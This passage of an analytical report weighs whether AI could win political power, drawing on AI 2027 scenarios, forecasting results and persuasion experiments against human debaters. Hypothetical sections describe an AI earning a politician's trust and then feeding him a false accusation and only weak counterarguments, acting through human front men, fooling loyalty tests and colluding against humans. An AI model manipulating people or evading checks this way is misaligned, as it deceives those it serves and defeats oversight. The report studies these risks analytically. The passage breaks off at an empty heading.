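The reader thought the starting chance was so small that success would remain unlikely even after the increase. Kastner stressed that the chief executive begins with power and prestige, and is the kind of person who could rise this way, at least at first, with luck and political acumen. In this report's terms, he already has standing, and the AI adds skill and scale. This is a reason not to use an ordinary citizen's starting chance for him, though it doesn't tell us whether his is 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. The same reader thought the US had more than a 1 in 10 chance of rejecting China's offer in *AI 2027* even without manipulation. That part of the story therefore needs very little political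 genius, since multiplying the odds by ten raises a 1 in 10 chance to about 53%.

It also matters whether the limit of ten applies to the whole plan or to each step. Suppose the chief executive must win three separate contests and has a 1 in 20 chance in each. Without help, he wins all three 1 time in 8,000. If the AI multiplies his odds by ten in each contest, he wins all three about 4% of the time, more than 300 times as often. Accepting a factor of ten for each contest therefore means accepting a much larger one overall, unless the executive's opponents learn from their early defeats.

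After other commenters pointed out Agent-5's politics score, the reader changed his mind and thought the plan was more likely than not to work, given wildly superhuman political skill. He still thought his objection applied to a weaker AI, which is the kind that matters for the claim about expert skill at scale.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that skill at the level of the best humans would be enough. He wrote that a single robot would have to be vastly superhuman at fighting to defeat the US army in a land battle, but that a million merely expert robots could probably do it, and that Agent-5 is a collective of millions. Kastner tentatively agreed, provided the AI also knew extremely well what everyone involved wants and knows, and could influence all of them in a coordinated way.

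The robot analogy works for some kinds of politics and fails for others. A million robots can fight a million different soldiers, and a million copies of an AI can talk to a million different voters. But if they all lobby the same president, they soon run out of new things to tell him. A political operator also needs people's consent, while robots can win without it. Kastner's version is more convincing because it doesn't depend on numbers. A president may easily resist one lobbyist, but find it much harder when his staff and allies have separately picked up the same slightly biased account and his briefings repeat it.

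### Influence through advice

An AI could reach that position by being useful. Suppose a politician's AI warns him about a problem in an infrastructure bill. He ignores the warning, his state spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and next time he listens. After many good warnings, the AI tells him that a trusted adviser is secretly undermining him. The claim is false, but his chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away, a think tank report shows that the adviser's past suggestions turned out badly, and constituents are writing in about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks the AI for counterarguments, it gives him the weakest ones available.

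The politician cannot see that several of these sources trace back to the same AI. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each report triples the odds. Six independent reports would multiply the odds by 729 and raise the probability to about 88%. If all six come from one source, they should count as a single report and raise it to only about 3%. The AI gets its effect from being in many places and deciding what the politician reads, so none of the reports has to be brilliantly written.

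Officials already use AI in their work. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. In Britain, police supported a ban on visiting Israeli football fans with evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier trip to the UK that the team never made. The British case shows that officials sometimes act on AI output without checking it. But the false evidence was an error rather than manipulation by the AI. Other people found the error, and the local police chief resigned over it.

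Critics of the adviser argument reply that human technical advisers have long held this position. They often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. These advisers have real influence, but democracies have survived. AI advisers might be a similar problem, unless events become so fast and complicated that leaders can't follow them even with help from other advisers who disagree. Developers will probably also restrict what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems themselves can be trusted.

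Defenders answer that the comparison leaves out the checks on human advisers. A biased scientist advises a few people, who still do most of their own thinking and can easily talk to someone else. An AI might advise thousands of officials while also summarising the documents and conversations that could have corrected its advice. Politicians who checked everything would move more slowly than rivals who didn't.

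The two sides disagreed less than it first appeared, because the critic had mostly been picturing weaker systems. He accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a system between Agent-4 and Agent-5 on every question of strategy. He still thought it odd to call this persuasion, since it comes from the AI's competence. That is fair, but in politics, whether people defer to the AI matters more than what we call it. A long record of good advice is one of the few ways a new AI system could earn standing.

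Officials may well have several AIs to consult, which would help. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind the leading company, because several firms were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. An official could then ask one company's AI to check another's advice. This protects her only if the systems don't make the same errors or collude. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

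### Many front men

An AI could also stay in the background and act through human front men who hold office or lead movements on its behalf. Proponents of this route think the AI could back many ambitious people and then concentrate on those who make progress, so it would not need to spot the next Napoleon in advance.

Adding more front men can make a conspiracy less likely to work, because they share a secret and any one of them might be exposed. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of being exposed, that these chances are independent, and that a single exposure ruins the whole scheme. Without the risk of exposure, a hundred front men would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. With it, the chance that nobody is exposed and at least one succeeds is about 15% with forty front men, but only about 8% with a hundred. Their chances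 of success would also not be independent if they were after the same office, since a country has only one president.

The view of power as an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and adapt, has the most force against this argument. Politicians copy successful methods and investigate rivals who do suspiciously well. They might overlook one newcomer with a remarkable run of luck, but they would probably notice dozens with similar speeches and unexplained sources of good advice.

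Defenders of this view point to Lenin, who failed for years before war gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis, and AI itself might cause one by putting many people out of work. They add that Lenin wrote about his plans long before he carried them out, which suggests that skill and determination mattered as well as luck. Many other revolutionaries published plans and failed, but Lenin's opponents had ample warning and still didn't stop him.

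People who notice a threat may also fail to act on it. In Kastner's scenario, rival chief executives suspect that the leading AI has hidden loyalties and are allowed to have their own AIs test it. The tests find nothing because the AI has learned to fool them, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy. An AI could also choose front men who hold useful positions. The head of a large AI company would be especially valuable, because the company's models talk to hundreds of millions of people and write software that runs almost everywhere.

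Rivals can adapt much faster if they have comparable AI, because they can look for unusual patterns and copy new methods almost as fast as their opponent's AI invents them. More people might also compete for power, leaving each with less. If one group has a long lead and keeps it secret, its opponents have only ordinary staff and weaker tools to work out what is happening. Kastner assumes such a lead in his scenario, and he accepts that a takeover becomes harder when several teams stay at a similar level.

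## The view that politics limits what any intelligence can gain

Sceptics doubt that playing politics better than people do now would gain much, though both previous views assume it would. They think political results depend mostly on luck, timing and what other people already want, so a system far cleverer than any party leader would do only a little better in the leader's place.

### The skill-ceiling argument

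Sceptics think politics has a fairly low skill ceiling because it is too noisy to reward extra skill. Noughts and crosses also has a very low ceiling, but that is because the game is so simple. A bright child can learn never to lose, and even a supercomputer can only draw against that child. Chess has a much higher ceiling, with a handful of players who beat everyone else and programs that beat those players.

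Activities that leave a lot of room for skill usually have fixed rules, a clear measure of success and little luck. A chess player can go back and find the move that lost the game, but a campaign manager who loses by two points can't tell whether the slogan, the economy or the rain was to blame. An AI that studied the same campaign would have the same difficulty, and it couldn't replay the election a million times, which is how chess programs improve. People also tend to push back when they notice someone steering them.

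Sceptics add that famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice. If political talent were like talent at chess, we might expect somebody who won in one country or period to win again in a very different one. There are few good examples of this, so what looks like genius may be a good match between a person and the circumstances. Luck alone can also produce an impressive career. If 1,000 politicians each fight ten contests at even odds, about one of them will win all ten, and biographers will write about that one.

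Lyndon Johnson's career offers evidence for both sides. He dominated the Senate, had little influence as vice-president, got a great deal through Congress as president, and by 1968 was too unpopular to keep seeking re-election. His ability can't have changed that much, so his position and the times must explain a lot. But he succeeded in two different jobs, and his years as Senate leader are hard to attribute to luck. Politicians also rarely get the chance to start again somewhere else, so the shortage of repeat winners is weaker evidence than it seems.

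The sceptics find no strong examples of extraordinary persuasion either. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. They say selling takes some skill, but past a fairly low level, the best predictors of a salesperson's success are finding the right audience and making many attempts. The importance of many attempts also supports the other side, because an AI can make far more than any salesperson.

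Some critics accept this argument about mass persuasion but reject it about persuading individuals. A politician addressing a crowd has to use the same words for everyone, and pollsters have already found many of the words that appeal to voters. A private conversation leaves much more room for improvement. A candidate who spent fifteen minutes alone with each voter could keep bringing up, unprompted, whatever that voter cared about most. No candidate has the time, so human campaigns provide little evidence of how well this would work.

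Critics also say that chatbots are already unusually good at winning trust, and point to patients who rated an AI above the average doctor. This may be because a 600-word reply from a person shows effort, and people respond to a chatbot's reply as if it did too. That advantage could fade once people get used to machines that write at length without effort.

At least some sceptics concede that more intelligence would keep helping in a noisy field, though each increase would help less than the one before. They and their opponents then disagree about how quickly the gains shrink, and political scientists have some evidence on that.

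### Campaigns, presidents and gullibility

The strongest evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reviewed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero, both in the 40 existing experiments and in the nine new ones. Kalla and Broockman concluded that zero is the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising affect that choice.

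They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on identifying the voters who would care. Contacting voters long before election day could also persuade them, but the effect faded before they voted. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

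This is strong evidence about ordinary campaigning but weaker evidence about a much better persuader, because the messages came from normal canvassers, callers and leaflets, and their average effect of zero doesn't show what the best possible conversation would do. In another experiment, published in 2016, Broockman and Kalla found that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, so technique can matter a good deal on some subjects. But campaigning probably had no average effect because most voters know which party they support and have already heard the arguments, and an AI would face the same voters. The experiments also didn't measure effects on legislators, who bargain as well as listen.

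George Edwards, a political scientist who studies the US presidency, makes a similar case about leaders. In *The Strategic President* (2009), he argues that successful presidents seldom change many minds, but recognise when conditions already favour a policy and act before those conditions change. After the 1964 election, Johnson's Democrats held 295 of the 435 House seats and 68 of the 100 Senate seats, and in 1965 Congress passed Medicare and the Voting Rights Act. The Democrats lost 47 House seats in 1966, and Johnson then had much more trouble getting bills through Congress, although he was as skilled as before.

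A big majority doesn't fully explain Johnson's success. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed before the landslide, and as Senate leader he had found a large majority harder to unite than a narrow one. Edwards argues that skill matters, but only at the margins. His evidence comes from a small number of human presidents, so it can't show the upper limit of what political skill can achieve. If he is right, an AI with superb charm would gain less than its designers hoped. However, an AI that was very good at spotting when a policy had become possible would have the skill he thinks successful presidents have.

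The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier extends the sceptical case from voters and legislators to people in general. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that humans are hard to fool because gullible ancestors would have done badly. People check a claim against what they already believe, look at the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has a motive to mislead them. He calls this "open vigilance". He argues that people who are too tired or distracted to do this properly mostly reject the new claim, so trying to overwhelm them is unlikely to work.

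Mercier explains why so many people believe false things by arguing that they often don't act on those beliefs. Large numbers of Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring. If they had really thought so, many would have tried to rescue the children. Most did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review, though one man turned up with a gun. A persuader who wants votes, money or signatures needs to instil beliefs that people will act on.

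His argument is strong against the idea of an AI that can talk anyone into anything, but it does less to rule out one that passes people's checks. Open vigilance makes people receptive to good reasons and reliable sources, so a system with better evidence and a long record of sound advice should persuade them, and they would be right to listen. But the system could later use that record to mislead them, as in the story of the politician and his falsely accused adviser. These defences also evolved to deal with human speakers, who get tired, forget what they said last month and cannot look up every fact in a second. Nobody knows how well the defences work against a speaker without those weaknesses.

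### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn the sceptical view into a testable prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI far outperforms humans at a few tasks, such as chess, where human slowness is a serious handicap. But they think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and that humans already perform close to the limit this sets.

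They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" in two such areas. The first is "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the last condition critical. They complain that tests of AI persuasion often only ask people whether they believe something, or ask them to give a small bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The criticism is fair, but the condition also excludes most political work from their prediction. Adams, Baker and Cole each gained from their three-way trade, so an AI that arranged such trades better than any human broker would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

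They also admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience. That choice could decide whether an AI counts as superhuman at persuasion. Suppose a human and an AI are equally persuasive for the first hour, but the AI wins because it is still cheerful and attentive in the fortieth. Its advantage could be classed as superhuman persuasion or only as stamina, though the person it persuaded would see little difference.

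Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have changed their prediction. The essay still contained the passage in August 2026, and *At a glance*, their index of later essays up to that month, lists no title that announces a change of mind on either subject. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated the broader view that AI will transform society over decades, because many obstacles lie between a new capability and its effects.

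*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that both predictions are already failing. On persuasion, it cites suicides linked to chatbots and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, beat humans in most one-to-one debates. The experiment doesn't meet the terms of the prediction, because it measured opinions rather than actions against people's own interests, and the human debaters were ordinary people. The deaths are terrible and do involve people acting against their own interests, but they don't show how often chatbots have such an effect or whether a trained human would have had less. The evidence on forecasting is much better.

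### How well AI forecasts political events

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records.

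AI systems quickly gained on human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on a test called ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. A year later, in October 2025, the median member of the public ranked 22nd because new AI systems had moved ahead. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still led, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. That projection was for standard models with a standard prompt. Start-ups add a scaffold, a program that takes a model through a long research process. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

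The best-known forecasting contest between people and AI systems is the Metaculus Cup, which covers about fifty events each season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI came third. During the summer contest, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it. On 5 September, a bot became the first to win a seasonal Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. It also says a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute runs.

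One Cup is not much evidence, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten when Alexander looked at the summer standings. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who had doubted AI a year earlier and now works with one of the start-ups, calls such tournaments "exhibition results" and not strict head-to-head tests. It also says that parity on ForecastBench means only that the scores are statistically indistinguishable.

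Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objects that AI has not faced the right opponents. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's certified superforecasters, who work in teams, and says that the big AI developers have ignored the company's open invitation to a proper contest. *Not So Fast* adds that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which are very different from questions about a new geopolitical crisis. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but trained teams forecasting geopolitical events are the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor specified.

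The forecasting prediction has not failed yet. The prediction was that AI would not go meaningfully beyond trained humans, especially those working in teams, and so far AI has caught up with very good individuals. If humans are near the limit, AI scores should now level off. Alexander expects to have a good idea of whether they do within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting accuracy will level off soon. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than very simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film takings. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep contests even. Compared with always saying 50%, good forecasters improve the Brier score by about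 0.04 in sport but by about 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical.

An improvement of 0.13 leaves Metaculus's professionals with a score of about 0.12, and the argument is about how much of that remaining error a better forecaster could remove. Suppose the true chance of every event were either 14% or 86%. A forecaster who knew those chances exactly would still score 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.12, so nobody could beat the professionals. If the true chances were 5% or 95%, a perfect forecaster would score just under 0.05, less than half the professionals' score. We can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth, because we never observe the true chances.

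Alexander tries to guess the limit from past advances, such as the gap between the best human chess players and the best programs. His estimates imply that when a market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He says some of the inputs are guesses, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. The estimates are still useful because they describe a forecaster who is clearly superhuman but uncertain about almost everything.

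### Forecasting and political judgement

Reeves thinks the forecasting results are weak evidence about other skills. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* he compares the sceptics to people who notice that AI can't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, and conclude that superintelligence won't matter much. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but only slightly so at forecasting. He tentatively accepts persuasion as a fair test of the sceptical view and isn't yet convinced that AI is superhuman at it.

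Forecasting overlaps with political judgement. A whip has to estimate how many members will vote for a bill, and a party leader has to guess whether a coalition will last until spring. People also differ in how well they forecast. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That counts against the idea that political foresight is all luck, but it also shows that even the best forecasters are less accurate further ahead.

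But a forecaster predicts a vote, while a political operator tries to change it. A whip who knows that a bill will fail by three votes also needs to know which three members might switch and what each would want. That requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the whip takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

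Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose senators who get a dam for their state vote with the leadership 90% of the time. A forecaster can use that figure to predict votes, but an operator needs to know whether offering a dam would change a hostile senator's vote. The figure doesn't show that, because the leadership may give dams mainly to senators who already support it.

Forecasting and political work also draw on different information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes AI's success largely to speed, since a model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. In one case an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. That ability would greatly help a campaign's research department, but it would help less with a committee chair who has told two friends her real objection to a bill and never written it down. AI forecasting results are therefore decent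 evidence about the part of political judgement that involves reading a public situation, but weak evidence about choosing what to do and whom to approach.

### Small advantages over many encounters

Even if the sceptics are right that nobody can do much better than a skilled human in a single encounter, a small advantage can decide a contest of many encounters. Suppose each delegate choosing a party's leader has a 50% chance of backing a particular candidate, and an AI speaks to all of them and raises that chance to 52%. No delegate would notice anything unusual. But if they decide independently, the candidate's chance of winning a majority rises with the number of delegates.

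| Number of delegates | Chance of a majority without the AI | Chance of a majority with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 101 | 50% | about 66% |
| 1,001 | 50% | about 90% |
| 10,001 | 50% | over 99.9% |

A persuader with a small advantage does little better than chance with one delegate, but across thousands, the luck in individual decisions mostly cancels out and the advantage remains. Randomness therefore limits a persuader much less with a large group than with one person.

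The calculation assumes a close contest. If each of 1,001 delegates starts with a 45% chance of backing the candidate and the AI raises that to 47%, the candidate still loses about 97% of the time, which fits Edwards's view that skill matters at the margins. The calculation also assumes that delegates decide independently. If most of them follow a few union leaders, only a few decisions count, and the advantage shrinks towards the top row. An opponent with a similar AI could cancel it. And if the effect on each person is truly zero, as Kalla and Broockman found on average for ordinary campaign contact, even a million conversations will have no effect.

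Prediction markets are an example of both the gain and its limits. Hindustan Times reports that one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Alexander explains that AI can look for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets a week, while a human may need hours to find and analyse one. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

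## Persuasion and persuasive writing: AI against expert humans

Researchers have compared AI with skilled humans more thoroughly at persuasion than at any other political skill. In 2021, an AI debating system fell short of professional debaters. By 2025, GPT-4 was beating ordinary people in online debates when it had their personal details, and eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* reports that it won 64.4% of the debates with a clear winner. In 2026, AI also won a large test against champion debaters and professional canvassers, but apparently because it could write much more text in little time.

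### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues work at Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. Three measured political attitudes and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose the comparison most favorable to AI.

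The attitude experiments covered ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, though participants could leave after two. The researchers told the AI models to rely on information because a 2025 study in *Science* had found that this worked best.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten policies by voting for those they expected to argue best. Debaters and tournament winners had good reason to try hard, because they earned a bonus for each conversation, which would have reached £15 if they had matched the AI's effect.

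| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
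| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, roughly one and a half times the debaters'. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

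Averages could hide an exceptionally persuasive individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, which is 4 points below the AI. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, so the individual estimates are imprecise. If listeners' changes of attitude typically vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, an average over 18 listeners would typically be off by about 5 points by chance, which is more than the AI's lead over the debaters.

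The researchers dealt with this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average, which also makes an exceptional debater harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (some debaters had two) were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16. So there is no sign that anyone in the sample was better than the AI. But 275 people is a small sample for finding someone as skilled as Lyndon Johnson, and most of them had no special record of persuading anyone.

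The results also show that humans were not close to the limit of persuasive skill, at least in this kind of conversation. The elite debaters did less than 4 points better than randomly chosen members of the public, which on its own might suggest that there was little left to gain, but the AI did another 4.6 points better than the debaters.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Human players of some board games have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders would do the same, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed them what the AI would have said in their place and how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also talk to the AI and read its instructions.

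After eight hours of training, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Longer training might do more, since the course was short and many of the debaters had never before been told which of their conversations worked.

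Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. Uncoached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI persuaders write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

| | Coached debaters | Slowed AI | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 59 | 55 | 294 |
| Seconds per reply | 110 | 92 | Under 1 |
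| Exchanges per conversation | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Words per conversation (approximate) | 280 | 350 | 1,900 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 5 | About 12 | About 37 |
| Effect compared with coached debaters (points) | – | 0.0 | +4.1 |

The word totals were calculated by multiplying the averages above them, and the figure for the debaters' claims was calculated from their reported increase. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. The experiment imposed both limits at once, so it doesn't show whether the short messages or the long waits reduced the lead more. It does rule out the explanation that the AI led because people stay longer with an AI, since the slowed AI's conversations had almost as many exchanges as the unrestricted AI's.

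The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the advantage. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. As one would expect, slowing the AI also lowered people's scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

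But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. The slowed AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI for the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. The debaters may therefore have persuaded people more with each claim.

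Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and the feeling of having learned something was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. People's responses to false claims fit poorly with the theory that listeners vigilantly check what they hear, although people can't check much during a 14-minute chat with a stranger.

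### Volume and skill

Judged by what people did in response, the unrestricted AI was the better persuader. If it won because it wrote more, it is fair to ask whether it was more skilled. But chess programs also win partly by examining far more positions than a person can, and people still accept those wins as real. Writing 37 relevant claims about a policy also requires knowing them, and most people would run out long before that even if they could type instantly.

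However, the rules made the gap in volume larger than it might be in a real campaign. The software blocked copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and people couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The debaters' eight hours of research would have been more useful if they could have pasted in the results. A professional campaign would have a file of good answers ready to send, and nobody has tested the AI against humans equipped like that.

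Making more claims can also substitute for another political skill, reading people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer one possible explanation for their results: the more claims a listener hears, the more likely they are to hear the argument that matters to them. If each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument, someone who makes 5 claims has a 23% chance of hitting on it, compared with 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. A whip who has known a member for ten years may need only one attempt. The AI's method of making many claims works well on a patient stranger, but a busy committee chair may stop listening after the third.

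The AI's advantage may also shrink in speech. People talk at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters produced text. The AI's average message would take about two minutes to say aloud, and most listeners would interrupt. So an AI that had to persuade someone in a meeting would lose much of the advantage it had in these experiments, unless it was also good at what matters more in person.

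The tie at human speed is still impressive, because the slowed AI matched elite debaters who had practised for weeks and studied its methods. A company can run thousands of copies of it, so the tie may matter more than the AI's win without limits for the view that expert skill at very large scale would be enough. The text format is also relevant to politics, since American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

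### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, and then chose how much of their £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers came from a British firm, Appco UK, that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments and was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is more precise, with a range of 11.3p to 18.1p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

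Earlier work by several of the same researchers had left this result in doubt. It found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. After the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy and on helping them plan when and how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

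But participants could give at most £1, which the experimenters had just given them, whereas the firm's real donors gave an average of about £36.50 each. The canvassers, who raise money face to face, were also working in an unfamiliar medium, where a friendly manner and a charity's jacket couldn't help them. A fair test would ask for a regular payment from the donor's own bank account and let the canvassers speak.

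### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

| | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (range 0.4 to 3.3) |
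| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (range −1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (range 0.5 to 2.4) |

The AI's effect had mostly faded, and the humans' was too small to detect. The part of the AI's effect that remained is some evidence that people had not just been telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear. It is also evidence against a suspicion that the AI overwhelms people with text they have no time to examine. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the share of the AI's effect that remained was at least as large as the share of the humans'.

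About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and the same choice, and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

How much the fading matters depends on the job. A campaign can hold its conversations in the week of the vote. A party leader who needs a member's support through a year of committee hearings would have to keep persuading that member. An AI could easily come back every week, but nobody knows whether further conversations would add to the effect, just maintain it or start to annoy people. Human operators solve this problem by building relationships, so they don't have to start from nothing each time.

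### People and settings outside the experiments

The participants and persuaders were strangers, which suits an AI. In real life, many of the most persuasive messages come from people we know. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote, and Lyndon Johnson did much of his work with colleagues he saw every day. The AI's lead over strangers may not extend to a persuader the listener already trusts.

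The people being persuaded had also agreed to take a paid survey. They gave the AI 14 minutes of attention, which Hackenburg and colleagues admit would be hard to get outside a study. The participants had little reason to resist, unlike a legislator under pressure from a party and donors. The human persuaders did not include any politicians, experienced salespeople or negotiators.

The evidence that good human persuaders would beat AI if they could use warmth and sympathetic listening is weaker than one might expect. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI led humans who argued this way by 6.0 points. In separate research that the paper cites, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled listening did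 not make video conversations more persuasive. But the persuaders in these studies were not known for being exceptionally warm or good at listening, and none of them could offer the listener anything in return for agreeing.

The experiments used six AI models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have all released stronger models since, so the results probably understate how well AI would do in the same test today. The difference may be small, because a model that is better at programming or mathematics isn't necessarily more persuasive, and the tested models could already write faster than anyone can read.

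### Voters and presidential candidates

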